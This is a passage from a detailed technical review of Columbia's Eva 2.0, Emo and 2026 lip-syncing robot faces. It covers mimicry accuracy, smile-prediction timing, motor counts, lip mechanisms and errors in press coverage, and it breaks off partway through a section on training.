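| Generative network, briefly trained inverse model | 53.48% | 0.98 |
| One network from landmarks to motors | 52.81% | 1.03 |
| Nearest match to the input landmarks | 49.3% | 0.98 |
| Generative network, then nearest match | 45.74% | 1.06 |
| Generative network, untrained inverse model | 30.34% | 1.39 |

These percentages must come from the robot's own face, since nobody knows the correct motor commands for a human face. They measure how well each method recovers commands the robot has carried out, not whether the robot can copy a person.

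The full pipeline scored best on both measures, but its lead in accuracy was small. It beat the single network by 1.76 percentage points, which with ten motors is about one more correct motor in every six expressions. It beat the version with the briefly trained inverse model by 1.09 points, or about one more correct motor in every nine expressions.

The team trained each model three times from different random starting points and reported standard errors of about 0.05 points, so the gaps are probably not due to chance in training. But a person looking at the robot would be unlikely to notice a difference this small.

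On real photographs, the fully trained inverse model outperformed the briefly trained one by more than 19 points. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared on generated pictures, probably because the model had learned to use fine details in photographs that were missing or wrong in the generated pictures.

A better generative network might not help much, though. The single network, which skips the picture, did almost as well, so the landmarks may be what limits accuracy. Fifty-three points contain much less information than a photograph, and different motor settings can put the points in nearly the same places.

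The pipeline compares more favorably on command distance than on the percentage of correct positions. The percentage counts a motor that is one position off as just as wrong as one at the opposite end of its range, although the smaller error might only weaken a smile slightly. The pipeline's command distance was about 19 percent lower than the single network's and 15 percent lower than that of the version with the briefly trained inverse model.

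Chen and colleagues calculated their image and landmark distances as straight-line (Euclidean) distances. If they did the same for the commands, across all ten motors, a wrongly set motor was typically about 1.6 positions off with the full pipeline and about 1.9 with the single network. The pipeline made nearly as many mistakes as the single network, but on this assumption they were smaller.

Chen and colleagues conclude that splitting the task in two was "a prudent design choice", but their results support this only weakly. The simpler method, a single network, can also be trained without paired human and robot expressions, because babbling supplies the pairs of landmarks and commands it needs. The reason to generate a picture first is the somewhat smaller errors, and the team did not show that these lead to a visibly better copy.

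### The test with human faces

The team also tested the robot on 380 frames of people with clear expressions, taken from ten video clips of eight people. The clips came from a research database of facial expressions and from online videos. (The paper's introduction gives the figures as 12 people and nearly 400 expressions.) The robot carried out the pipeline's commands for each frame, and the team measured how far the landmarks on its face were from the person's rescaled landmarks.

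The robot's landmarks were closer to the person's than a random baseline's were. This is the only measurement in the paper that covers the whole process, from a human face to the physical robot, and it shows that the method works on people whose faces were not used in training.

However, the test compared the full pipeline only with random commands. It therefore cannot show whether the pipeline copies people better than the single network or the nearest-match methods, where the earlier results were so close. The 380 frames also cover less variety than their number might suggest, because they came from only ten clips and frames from the same clip tend to be alike.

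The measurement also depends on the rescaling. If the formula turned someone's slight smile into a broad one, the robot would score well for making a broad smile. The team published photographs of people alongside photographs of the robot copying them, but did not ask viewers to match the two or name the expressions.

The test also did not cover movement. The networks process each frame without information about the previous one, so a small change in the landmarks could make a motor jump suddenly. Still frames would not reveal this.

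Copying facial expressions was only part of the lab's goal. In its announcement, Columbia called Eva a laboratory experiment and said mimicry is "a far cry" from the complex ways people communicate with their faces.

### Why copying always lags

Chen and colleagues report that Eva 2.0 responds within 0.18 seconds. They do not break this figure down, so it may not include all the time the motors need to move the skin.

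People take longer than that to mimic a face. In *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues (2026) filmed 26 adults watching the android Nikola smile and frown. The viewers copied its lowered brows and raised lip corners after about 0.4 to 1 second, similar to the 0.5 to 0.9 seconds that earlier research found between people. They copied its parted lips and dropped jaw sooner, from about 0.2 seconds. Eva 2.0 does not seem slow by human standards, although the figures are not strictly comparable because Hsu and colleagues measured how long one moving face lagged behind another.

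Eva 2.0 always lags behind the person it copies, because the person's face must move far enough to shift the landmarks before the software can detect an expression. The camera then captures the image, OpenPose finds the landmarks, the two networks run, and the commands travel to the robot over WiFi. Finally, the motors turn and the cords stretch the skin. Faster equipment can shorten most of these steps, but it cannot eliminate the delay.

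Science News' *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile* reports that most humanoid robots also smile back after a noticeable delay, often because they imitate a person's face in real time. The lab's 2024 paper on Emo, *Human-robot facial coexpression*, states that delayed mimicry "looks disingenuous".

That may be too harsh, since Eva 2.0 reacts quickly and people also mimic each other after a delay. But the lab wanted the robot to smile at the same time as the person, so its software would have to predict the smile.

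## Emo in 2024: 26 actuators and a smile in time

Columbia announced Emo on March 27, 2024, the day *Science Robotics* published *Human-robot facial coexpression*. Yuhang Hu, one of Lipson's doctoral students and second author on the Eva 2.0 paper, led the project. Boyuan Chen, who had moved to Duke University, was a co-author.

Coexpression means making a facial expression at the same time as another person. Hu's team trained Emo's software to detect the first small movements of a person's face, predict the expression they lead to and start the motors early. The software predicted smiles about 839 milliseconds ahead, which gave the robot that long to form its own.

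### Where the 26 motors are

The paper's abstract lists 26 degrees of freedom for Emo, and Columbia's announcement, *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024), lists 26 actuators. The two counts match because each actuator is a motor that moves one thing.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Develop Horrifying Face-Mimicking Robot* counts Emo's 26 actuators twice, as "26 different motors and 26 actuators". It says the motors make symmetrical expressions and the actuators allow less symmetrical ones, as if they were separate parts. Quartz ran the same text, including the mistake. Tomorrow's World Today reports 24 motors, which conflicts with the abstract and is probably an error.

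Despite the double count, Gizmodo's report adds two details from the full paper that Columbia's announcement leaves out. Three motors move the neck, and most of the motors are "symmetrically distributed", except for the one that moves the jaw.

These details suggest that the 26 motors include the three in the neck. That leaves 23 for the head, with one moving the jaw and 22 that can form 11 left-right pairs. If the neck motors were extra, the face would have 25 motors besides the jaw, and 25 cannot divide into pairs. In *Emo-tional Intelligence in Robots*, Bild also describes the 26 actuators as tilting and rotating the head.

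So the face, eyes and jaw together probably have 23 motors, although Evarts and most news reports describe all 26 as facial. The argument from pairs is not conclusive, because a single motor on the midline, like the one that tilted both of Eva's eyes, would change the count.

| Region | Motors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 3 | Gizmodo, from the paper |
| Jaw | 1 | Gizmodo, from the paper |
| Brows, eyelids, eyes, cheeks and lips together | 22 | Subtraction from 26, if the total includes the neck |

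Columbia's announcement and the press reports don't break down the 22 actuators any further. Some must move the brows and others the mouth, since Hu told Science News that Emo can raise its eyebrows, frown and smile.

### What changed from Eva's 25

Emo had 26 servos, only one more than Eva had four years earlier, but the lab distributed them very differently.

| Part | Eva (2020) | Emo (2024) |
|---|---|---|
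| Neck | 6 | 3 |
| Jaw | 2 | 1 |
| Skin, eyes and eyelids | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 25 | 26 |

If the count above is right, Emo has five more motors than Eva for the skin, eyes and eyelids, because its neck and jaw use four fewer and it has one more in total. A neck needs only three motors, one each for nodding, turning and tilting sideways. Eva's six-legged platform could also lift the whole head, but that adds little to an expression.

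The bigger change is that the left and right sides of Emo's face can probably move separately. Each of Eva's 12 skin servos pulled two matching points at once. Giving each point its own motor would have taken 24 for the skin alone, more than Emo has for the skin, eyes and eyelids together.

Emo therefore probably has fewer kinds of skin movement than Eva, but can make them on one side at a time. For example, if each eye has two motors, as in Eva 2.0, and each eyelid has one, 16 motors remain for the skin, or eight on each side, compared with Eva's 12 two-sided pulls.

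"Symmetrically distributed" probably describes where the motors sit, with a matching motor on each side. Gizmodo takes it to mean that the motors make symmetrical expressions, but the notes that accompany the project's data support the first reading. In *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that they had the robot make symmetrical expressions while collecting training data because they thought these would cover most situations and allow a smaller model. They would not have needed to make that choice if the face could only move symmetrically.

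In 2024, Emo's motors could probably produce a lopsided smirk, but its control software had learned only from symmetrical faces, so it would have had no examples of that expression.

It is less clear how the motors' movement reaches the skin. Both Evas used cords, which can only pull. When Hu and colleagues criticize cable-driven faces in their 2026 paper on lips, they cite the papers on Eva and Eva 2.0 but not the 2024 paper, which they cite elsewhere. This suggests that Emo had already replaced cords with something more rigid that could also push, at least in most of the face.

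The lab also released less about Emo's hardware than about Eva's, whose design was open. Emo's data record lists training data, trained networks and software, but no mechanical designs, so another group could use these files to study how the software works but not to build the head.

### A removable skin and cameras in the eyes

Emo's soft silicone skin attaches to the mechanism with magnets (30, according to Gizmodo). The team can remove the skin for repairs or swap it for one with a different appearance. To replace the mask on Eva, a builder had to glue 24 strips of cloth, each at the end of a wire, to the new mask.

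Motors move Emo's face, and Evarts describes the magnets only as a way of attaching the skin. Some accounts make the magnets sound like part of the drive. For example, *Teaching robots the art of human social synchrony* (Jack, 2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science Robotics*, refers to "magnet-controlled" actuators.

Emo has 30 magnets but at most 22 motors to move the skin, so either some motors move more than one magnet or some magnets hold the skin to fixed points on the skull. Fixed points would be useful around the edge of the face, where the skin has to stay in place while the middle stretches.

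A new skin may be slightly thicker or sit differently, so the old motor commands may no longer produce quite the same expressions. The team could correct this by retraining the robot, which takes a few hours and needs no manual labeling.

Emo has a high-resolution color camera in each pupil, whereas Eva had no camera. This placement matters for eye contact because when the robot points its camera at someone's face, it also appears to look at them. On a video call, by contrast, people who look at the screen seem to look slightly away because the camera is above it.

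Emo's skin is blue, like Eva's, and Hu gave Science News a reason similar to the one Faraj and colleagues gave in 2020. Hu said that if people expect a robot to look human, they will always find some difference. If the face is blue, they can "think about it as a new species".

### Learning to control the face

Emo's software has two main neural networks. One predicts the expression a person is about to make, and the other, an inverse model, computes the motor commands to produce it. In Reuters' *Smiling robot face uses AI to mimic a person’s smile* (2024), Hu says Emo also has a model for detecting faces.

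The inverse model learned from a few hours of motor babbling, as Eva 2.0's had. The commands were random, although TechRadar's *Expression-matching robot will haunt your dreams* describes this stage as letting the robot make any expression it wanted. The team used a separate camera in front of the robot because Emo's own cameras face outward, and cropped each image to 480 by 320 pixels.

Keeping the expressions symmetrical made the learning problem much smaller. When both motors in a pair receive the same command, 11 pairs need only 11 values. If each motor had five possible positions, as in Eva 2.0, 11 pairs would allow about 49 million combinations, while 22 independent motors would allow about 2.4 quadrillion. Babbling could not cover all the combinations in either case, but a few thousand examples represent the smaller set far better.

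Emo's inverse model maps facial landmarks directly to motor commands, without the generated image that Eva 2.0 used as an intermediate step. Chen and colleagues had tested this direct mapping on Eva 2.0 and found it almost as accurate.

Leaving out the picture should also save computing time. Jack writes that the team upgraded Emo's software to run on lightweight computers, which leaves processing power for later functions such as speaking and listening.

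The abstract calls the second network an "inverse kinematic facial self-model", although self-models and inverse models work in opposite directions. Emo needs the inverse model to return a smile. Tomorrow's World Today reported that Lipson described the self-model by comparing Emo to a person who has practiced in front of a mirror and knows what their smile looks like even with their eyes closed.

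### Predicting a person's expression

The prediction network receives the positions of 113 landmarks on a person's face in nine consecutive video frames. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so the input is 9 × 113 × 2 = 2,034 numbers. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, nine frames cover about 0.3 seconds.

The network needs several frames because a single one cannot show movement. Slightly raised lip corners might mean that a smile is growing, that it is fading, or that the person's mouth naturally turns up. Over nine frames, the landmarks show which way the corners are moving and how fast.

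According to the data record, each training example pairs input landmarks with target landmarks. The network therefore outputs the shape of the predicted expression as a set of points, rather than labeling the person as happy or sad.

If someone's lip corners rise by a few pixels and their cheeks begin to lift, the prediction network returns the landmarks of a full smile. The inverse model then finds motor commands that would put Emo's landmarks in a similar arrangement. The software presumably also rescales the points, as Eva 2.0's did.

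The team trained the network on nearly 800 videos of people making facial expressions, according to Science News. Tomorrow's World Today says the videos came from YouTube. Evarts reports that this training also took a few hours.

Emo's network receives only the positions of points on a face, so it has no sign of a coming smile until the face moves. Evarts writes that Emo detects tiny changes as people "begin to form an intent to smile", which makes it sound as if the robot can detect an intention. Jack says more plainly that raised corners of the mouth suggest a happy expression will follow.

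The 839 milliseconds is therefore the time between an early, visible movement and the smile itself. Its length depends partly on which moment counts as the smile. Measuring to the first movement of the lip corners would leave little or no lead, while measuring to the smile's widest point would make the lead longer.

### How the lead absorbs the delay

Several news reports describe the 840-millisecond figure incorrectly. Popular Science's *A robot named ‘Emo’ can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds* says that Emo can respond to small facial shifts "within about 840 milliseconds", as if this were its reaction time. Emo would then take more than four times as long to respond as Eva 2.0, which takes 0.18 seconds. The headline also wrongly implies that Emo smiles 840 milliseconds before the person, when it is meant to smile at the same time. Tomorrow's World Today gives the lead as about 0.9 seconds.

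The lead is useful because the robot needs time to compute its response and move its skin. If *L* is the lead, *c* the computing time and *d* the delay in the motors and skin, the time to spare is

*s* = *L* − *c* − *d*

If *s* is positive, the robot can wait that long and then smile on time. If *s* is negative, the robot will be late even with a correct prediction.

Columbia's announcement does not give *c* or *d* for Emo, but figures from two other robots can show how the timing works. Eva 2.0's 0.18 seconds can stand in for *c*. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a face with 29 degrees of freedom, built at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and allows 0.5 seconds between a command and the resulting movement when scoring the robot's expressions. Using that delay for *d* gives *s* = 839 − 180 − 500 = 159 milliseconds.

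| Time relative to the person's smile | A robot that copies | A robot that predicts |
|---|---|---|
| −839 ms | Does nothing | Software predicts the smile |
| −659 ms | Does nothing | Commands are ready |
| −500 ms | Does nothing | Motors start, after a wait of 159 ms |
| 0 ms | Camera records the person's smile | Robot and person smile together |
| +180 ms | Motors start | Holds the smile |
| +680 ms | Robot smiles | Holds the smile |

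Both robots need 680 milliseconds to smile. Prediction lets the computer and motors start before the person's smile appears, but does not make them any faster. Emo's true figures could be quite different. For instance, Eva 2.0's 180 milliseconds may already include some of the motors' movement, in which case the example counts part of the delay twice.

Jack's commentary includes a drawing of the same idea, adapted from the paper, showing four moments from 0 to 1 second. At 0.33 seconds, the person's expression has started to change, and the predicting robot has already predicted the coming expression. At 0.67 seconds, the predicting robot's expression matches the person's, but the copying robot's still doesn't. The prediction comes only a third of a second before the match, much less than 839 milliseconds, so the drawing is probably schematic.

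Real smiles also vary in speed. If a quick smile gave only 400 milliseconds of warning, the robot in the example would smile 280 milliseconds late. With a slow smile, it would smile early unless the software waited longer. The training examples described in the data record specify what the face will look like but not when, so matching the speed of each smile may be difficult.

### How often it worked

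The team tested the system on hundreds of videos that were not in its training data. Science News reports that, in thousands of tests, the robot predicted the person's expression correctly and re-created it in sync more than 70 percent of the time.

This result is promising because success required both a correct prediction and a good enough imitation. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the other cases. Missing a smile would leave Emo no worse than a robot that only copies expressions, while smiling when the person is about to look upset would be much worse.

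False alarms could also be more common in conversation than in videos chosen for their expressions, because most of the time people are not about to smile. If the software checked a neutral face once a second and wrongly predicted a smile 1 percent of the time, Emo would make 36 unwanted smiles an hour.

A baseline would also help, but neither Columbia's announcement nor the press reports give one. The most informative baseline would be a very simple rule, such as predicting a smile whenever the lip corners rise, which might do nearly as well as a neural network if smiles were common in the test videos. Comparing Emo with a robot that copies expressions without predicting them would also show how much closer in time the predicted expressions were to the person's.

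The abstract gives a lead time only for smiles, 839 milliseconds. Frowns and raised eyebrows may develop faster or with less warning, so Emo's lead time for them may differ.

Recorded videos are also limited because the people in them cannot react to the robot. In a live meeting, Emo might smile slightly too early and the person might smile back. The prediction would then look correct even though the robot had caused the smile. Lipson's experience suggests that this could happen. In *Alarming Robot Anticipates Your Smile, Returns Horrific Imitation*, Landymore quotes Lipson telling *New Scientist*, "I'm a jaded roboticist, but I smile back at this robot."

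### Reactions from outside the lab

Rachael Jack, who studies psychology and neuroscience at the University of Glasgow, was largely positive about the study and called the team's approach "simple and elegant". Jack sees a lack of "social synchrony" as one reason conversations with robots feel awkward. People coordinate their nods, smiles, gestures and speech with each other, and most robots do not. Jack thinks skills of this kind could greatly improve trust between people and robots.

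But Jack also writes that the success of Emo's new skills will depend on how its conversation partners perceive them. To find out, Jack suggests varying one feature of Emo's expressions at a time, such as when a smile starts or which parts of the face move, and measuring how much people trust the robot or engage with it. For example, experimenters could have Emo smile half a second early, on time or half a second late, and compare people's reactions.

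That experiment would address the main gap in the case for coexpression. The abstract states that coexpression feels more genuine than delayed mimicry, but it reports results only on prediction and control of the face. The authors say there that they believe coexpression could improve interaction. Hu went further in Columbia's announcement, saying that it does improve interaction and helps to build trust.

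Jack also points out that the study covers only facial expressions, while people communicate with gestures, gaze and small sounds such as "uhm" too. Chaona Chen, a researcher in human-robot interaction at the same university, told Science News that many people who meet a social robot for the first time are disappointed by how limited it is. Chen considers it important to improve robots' expressions in real time.

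Journalists who watched the lab's video were more impressed by the timing than by the face. New Atlas' *Robot head senses your smile before it happens* calls the smile "rather creepy". TechRadar found that Emo's expressions changed as quickly as the researcher's and were close to recognizable, but called them eerie. Landymore thought the robot had become very good at anticipating smiles but still produced a "horrific imitation" of one, and suggested trying the method on a more mechanically advanced head.

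These are only a few writers' impressions of a video, but they raise a reasonable doubt about how much timing alone can achieve, since a well-timed smile can still have the wrong shape. Hu had hoped Emo's blue skin would keep the robot out of the uncanny valley, but it did not prevent these reactions.

Popular Science quotes the researchers as advising caution about copying a pout or a frown, because people could take it as mockery. Matching someone's expression usually works for a smile, but a robot that scowls along with an angry person may make things worse. Emo's two networks predict an expression and reproduce it, but neither assesses whether reproducing it is appropriate.

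Lipson's team hoped to make Emo respond to what people say instead of only mirroring their faces. In 2024 Emo had no voice, and the team was working on connecting it to a large language model such as ChatGPT. Two years later, Liu and colleagues still grouped the 2024 robot with robot faces that respond to a person's visible behavior rather than the meaning of the conversation. Lipson also said in the announcement that people who develop or use such robots would need to consider the ethics.

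Emo needed a better mouth before it could hold a conversation. Hu told Science News that robots often talk by moving the jaw while the lips hardly move, and that people "immediately lose interest" when they see this.

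## The lip mechanism of the 2026 study

Hu's team developed a face with ten degrees of freedom in the lips and jaw to give the robot a better mouth. They submitted their paper on it to *Science Robotics* in March 2025, about a year after the journal published the Emo paper. The new paper came out on January 14, 2026.

### How the lips move

Servo motors move the mouth through linkages, which can push as well as pull. Hu and colleagues divide the ten degrees of freedom as follows.

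| Part | Degrees of freedom | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Lip corners | 4, two on each side | Each corner moves within a small area, including backward and forward |
| Upper lip | 3 | The lip moves up and down, and turns outward on the way down |
| Lower lip | 2 | The lip moves up and down, and tips outward on the way up |
| Jaw | 1 | The mouth opens and closes |

There is presumably one motor for each degree of freedom, though the paper is explicit about this only for the lip corners.

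A single motor can only move a lip corner back and forth along a fixed path. The new face has two motors stacked at each corner, and together they can place the corner anywhere within a two-dimensional area. They can pull it back for an "ee", push it forward for an "oo", or move it to positions off the direct path between the two.

Each corner of the mouth has its own pair of motors, so the left and right sides can move separately. The face should therefore be able to make a lopsided smirk, which neither Eva could do, although Hu and colleagues do not describe one.

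The upper lip has to do more than move up and down. When people pout, or say "w", "r" or "oo", the upper lip comes down and its edge turns outward. In the robot, a single movement lowers the part that holds the upper lip and turns it outward.

The lower lip tips outward as it rises, turning on a joint that no motor drives. Hu and colleagues call this joint "underactuated", which means the mechanism can move in more ways than it has motors. As the motors push the lip up, the joint turns freely and lets the lip adjust to the soft skin around it. This design needs one fewer motor and avoids forcing the silicone into a fixed angle, but the software cannot set the angle directly.

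The lips are one continuous band of silicone, so moving any part of them also stretches the rest. In Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?*, Lipson says that a smile made by lifting only the two corners "looks really weird and off". The five motors for the upper and lower lips can correct the shape between the corners.

The mechanism holds the lips at four places, probably one at each corner and one in each lip. If so, all three upper-lip motors act on the same holder. They may be able to tilt it to one side or push it forward as well as raise and lower it, but the paper does not explain what each motor does.

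### Why cords could not do this

Eva had five lip servos, which could raise the upper lip, pull the lower lip down, and draw the corners up, down or sideways. All of these movements pulled the lips away from the middle of the mouth.

Eva's cords moved the skin by pulling it toward holes in the skull. Puckering requires the corners of the mouth to move forward and toward each other, and sealing the mouth requires the lips to press together. Both movements need a force toward the middle of the mouth or away from the skull. The cords could not provide that force because there was no skull between the lips or in front of them to pull from.

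A simple model of one point on the lip shows the difference. Let *x* be how far the point has moved from its resting position toward the hole, *k* the stiffness of the skin and *F* the force from the motor. The point stops moving when the skin pulls back as hard as the motor pulls:

*kx* = *F*

A cord can only pull, so *F* is never negative and neither is *x*. When the motor releases the cord, the skin returns to its resting position and stops there. A rod can also push, which makes *F* and *x* negative and moves the lip past its resting position.

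For example, suppose it takes 0.05 newtons to move the lip by 1 mm. A cord that pulls with 0.25 newtons moves it 5 mm back. A rod can do this too, and can also push with 0.25 newtons to move the lip 5 mm forward. Real silicone is less regular than this, and neighboring motors stretch the same skin, but a cord still can't push the lip forward.

If a face's lips are slightly parted at rest, loosening the cords leaves them that way. The jaw can bring the lips closer, but the cords cannot press them together.

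Rods also help with speed. After a cord has pulled the lip open, the skin closes it only as fast as its elasticity allows. With a rod, the motor drives the lip in both directions. This is useful for a word like "papa", in which the lips close and open twice in quick succession.

Cords can do more in other arrangements. In the Tokyo face, for example, a ring around the mouth puckers the lips. The limitation Hu and colleagues describe therefore applies fully to faces like Eva, where every cord runs from the skin back to the skull, but only partly to cord-driven faces in general.

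### Connectors that snap off

Magnets attach the skin to the rods. The builder super-glues small connectors to the inside of the silicone, and each one snaps onto a holder at the end of the mechanism. The magnets line the skin up with the moving parts and let the builder pull the face off by hand.

Emo already had a magnetic skin in 2024, with 30 magnets according to Quartz. The four holders in the 2026 paper are consistent with that number because they are only for the lips.

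The magnetic connectors make it faster to improve the design, because the team could take the skin off, change a part and put the skin back on to check the result. Hu and colleagues had to keep adjusting positions until the mouth looked right, since a soft mouth seldom takes quite the expected shape, whereas an engineer can calculate in advance where a rigid robot arm will go. Lipson told Science News Explores that the work has an element of "arts and crafts".

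Changing the skin takes longer on a cord-driven face because the builder also has to reset the cords. Every cord has a zero point, the motor angle at which it is just taut. If a cord is too loose, the motor turns before the skin moves, and if it is too tight, it pulls the face out of shape even at rest. Eva had 24 wires that needed this adjustment. A rod has a fixed length and cannot go slack, so it needs much less adjustment after a skin change.

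The magnets probably limit how hard the motors can pull. A rod presses the connector and holder together when it pushes on the lip but tends to separate them when it pulls, and the magnet then has to be stronger than the tension in the skin. The paper doesn't give the magnets' strength.

The motors and linkages provide the ten degrees of freedom, and the magnetic connectors only join the skin to them. Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026) incorrectly reports that the connectors allow this movement. If the same rods were glued directly to the skin, the face would move in the same ten ways but would be much harder to repair.

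### Cameras, voice and computer

The face has cameras in its eyes, as Emo did, and the team again used a separate camera to record the face for training.

The microphone and speaker are more important for this study, since Emo had no voice in 2024. The speaker produces all of the robot's speech, so the lips only have to look right, not shape the sound. The microphone is for conversation. The lip-sync system starts from written text, which software turns into speech.

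Small computers in the robot's base control the motors. Eva had its computer in its skull, so moving the electronics to the base probably leaves more room for the rods. The computers also let the robot process motor commands locally, whereas Eva 2.0 received its commands over WiFi. Hu and colleagues say this keeps delays short but do not give a measurement.

### Forty sounds and twelve mouth shapes

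The team designed the mouth to cover 40 sounds, 24 consonants and 16 vowels. Hu and colleagues put the total for English at 37 to 41, depending on the dialect and how linguists count, and the average across the world's languages at around 30.

The robot does not need 40 different mouth shapes, because many sounds look alike. The team sorted them into 12 visemes, or visible mouth shapes, so each shape covers a little over three sounds on average. Some of the groups are:

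| Sounds | Mouth shape |
|---|---|
| "b", "p", "m" | Lips closed |
| "f", "v" | Upper teeth on the lower lip |
| "h", "l", "n" | Lips apart, upper teeth showing |
| "w", "r" | Lips pushed forward in a pout |

For these groups, Hu and colleagues cite the Preston Blair phoneme series, a set of mouth shapes named after a cartoon animator. The series suits this robot because a cartoon character's lips also have to match a voice they don't produce.

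The word "blue" uses three of the mouth's main abilities. Hu and colleagues describe its closed "b" and its long, rounded vowel, but they do not list the motor commands, so the last column of this table is an inference from how the mechanism works.

| Sound | Mouth shape | Likely movements |
|---|---|---|
| "b" | Lips closed | The jaw rises, the upper lip comes down and the lower lip comes up to meet it |
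| "l" | Lips apart, upper teeth showing | The jaw drops a little and the upper lip rises |
| "oo" | Small, round opening, lips forward | The corners move forward and inward, and both lips turn outward |

People make a "b" sound by releasing closed lips, so the robot's lips have to be closed before the sound begins. The motors therefore have to start moving before the speaker produces it.

People make the "l" mainly with the tongue. The paper does not describe a moving tongue, so the robot can only part its lips and show its teeth. This is probably good enough in the middle of a word, where the "l" comes briefly between two more noticeable lip shapes.

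For the "oo", the mouth has to hold its shape without trembling until the vowel ends. Servo motors suit this because they hold the angle the software commands. In fluent speech, people begin to round their lips before the vowel, so the corners of the robot's mouth would have to start moving forward during the "b" or the "l" to look natural.

The design turns the upper lip outward whenever it descends. This is right for the "oo" in "blue" but not for the "b", since people do not pout when they close their lips to make that sound. The robot may be able to flatten the lip by pulling the corners back or by using another upper-lip motor.

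This might be one reason the team found some sounds difficult. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), Lipson says they had particular trouble with "hard sounds like 'B'" and with puckered sounds such as "W". These sounds most need a tight seal or a pucker, the two movements the new mechanism was supposed to make possible.

Lipson expects the robot to improve "with time and practice", which suggests at least part of the problem is in the software. But Hu and colleagues also list more degrees of freedom among possible improvements, so they do not seem to think the mouth can already do everything it needs to.

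The paper's photographs show the face making the mouth shapes for individual sounds, such as the closed lips of a "p" and the rounded lips of an "oo". They are good evidence that the mouth can reach these shapes, but not that it can move between them at the speed of speech.

### Is this the same robot as Emo?

Columbia's Creative Machines Lab calls the 2026 face EMO, although neither the paper nor Columbia's announcement names it. The lab's *hello world_*, a web page for an album of AI-generated songs, presents the singer, EMO, as the robot from the lip study. Lipson also calls the robot EMO in an email quoted in The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*. Both sources write the name with an underscore at each end, but most news reports leave the underscores out.

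Besides the name, the two faces share cameras in the eyes and silicone skin held on by magnets. Emo was blue, and Science News Explores describes the later face as slightly blue-tinged. The 2024 paper's seven authors are all among the 15 on the 2026 paper.

The mouth has probably changed. Science News reported in 2024 that Emo's lips needed some work, and Quartz described a mostly symmetrical motor layout in which the jaw motor was the exception. The 2026 face has three motors for the upper lip, so one of them would also lack a left-right partner. This mismatch is weak evidence on its own, because Quartz also counted Emo's 26 actuators twice, but it supports the same conclusion as the Science News remark.

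Hu and colleagues cite the 2024 paper but do not describe the new face as a modified Emo. The team may have fitted a new mouth to the existing head or built another head. The lab most likely uses one name for successive versions of the robot.

Combining results from the two studies is therefore risky. The 2024 software predicts a smile from the person's face, so it should still work with the robot's new mouth. But different motors and rods could take more or less time to form the smile, and the 2026 paper does not repeat the 2024 test.

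### Are there still 26 motors?

Columbia Engineering says the 2026 robot has "26 facial motors". The paper gives only the ten degrees of freedom for the lips and jaw, with no total for the whole face. The two numbers are compatible, and Science News Explores correctly reports that 26 motors drive the face and the lips can move in ten ways.

The total of 26 motors is less certain than the ten, because it matches the number Evarts gave for Emo in Columbia's 2024 announcement. The lab may have redesigned the mouth without changing the total, perhaps by using motors from other parts of the face, or the university may have repeated the old figure. News reports from 2026 also give 26, but they don't resolve the uncertainty because they probably took the number from Columbia.

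It is also unclear whether all 26 motors are in the face. The 2024 total probably included three in the neck. The table shows how many motors would remain for the rest of the 2026 face in each case.

| | If 26 includes three neck motors | If all 26 are in the face |
|---|---|---|
| Lips and jaw | 10 | 10 |
| Neck | 3 | Not included |
| Brows, cheeks, eyes and eyelids | 13 | 16 |

If each eye also has two motors and each eyelid has one, only seven or ten remain for the brows and cheeks, while the lips alone would have nine. The mouth would then have about half or more of the motors that move the skin, which makes sense for a face designed to talk.

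New Atlas' *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you* places all 26 motors beneath the facial skin, which is correct only if the total excludes the neck motors.

Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* makes a more serious mistake in reporting that each of the 26 motors can move in up to ten degrees of freedom, which would give the face as many as 260. A servo motor turns one shaft about one axis, so it has one degree of freedom. The lips and jaw as a whole have ten.

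### What the lab has not published

Another group could not build the 2026 mouth from what the lab has released. The paper explains how each moving part works, but it does not give the motor model, the lengths of the rods, how far each part of the lips can move, the thickness of the skin or the cost of the face.

Hu and colleagues released about 194 megabytes of data: motor commands with matching images of the robot, computer-generated videos of the robot speaking, and videos for the evaluation. They describe a separate deposit as the code and trained model. Neither deposit's description mentions mechanical drawings, a parts list or motor specifications.

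Speed is probably the most important missing measurement. Hu and colleagues describe servo inertia and the delay between command and movement as problems for any physical face, but they do not report figures for their own. If the lips took, for example, 0.1 seconds each to close and open, closing and opening them twice for "papa" would take 0.4 seconds. If the speaker said the word in half a second, the lips would have only 0.1 seconds left to hold all their positions. With motors half as fast, the movements would take 0.8 seconds, which is longer than the word itself.

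For the "b", "p" and "m" sounds, the motors need enough force to close the lips completely against the pull of the silicone. Measuring how firmly the lips press together would help show whether the trouble with "B" that Lipson described comes from weak motors or inaccurate commands.

Columbia Engineering writes that realistic lip motion requires many small motors that can work "quickly and silently in concert", but neither its announcement nor the paper reports how loud this face is. Eva's servos were noisy enough to distract someone facing it. In a robot that holds conversations, loud motors could also interfere with the microphone.

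The lab has not reported how long the skin lasts. The rods push and pull the silicone at a few glued points, and speech repeats these movements constantly. If the lips closed twice a second, an hour of talking would flex them 7,200 times. The magnetic connectors make a worn skin easy to replace, but anyone using the robot every day would need to know how often to replace it.

By contrast, Faraj and colleagues released Eva's full design and parts list. The Creative Machines Lab still lists Eva among the open-source projects on its website, but lists the lip-sync robot only under research.

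The 2026 files are still useful for software work. Because they pair motor commands with pictures, other researchers can measure how the lips look at different settings and train their own networks on the results. They could also estimate, in pixels, how far the lips move. To build a similar mouth, however, they would have to choose the motors and design the linkages themselves.

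## How the 2026 face learned to speak, and how well it did

A mouth with ten degrees of freedom needs new motor commands many times a second while the robot talks. Earlier builders often wrote rules that linked each group of sounds to a fixed lip movement. Hu and colleagues object that this approach takes a lot of manual work and does not improve with more data. Their software instead generates a video of how the robot's face should look while saying a sentence, then finds motor commands that bring the real face close to the one in the video.

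### Filming the robot's own face

Training began with motor babbling in front of a camera, as it had for Eva 2.0 and Emo. The final collection had 20,000 frames, each paired with its motor commands.

The paper calls the camera front-facing in one place and side-view in another. A side view would show how far the lips protrude, which is hard to judge from the front.

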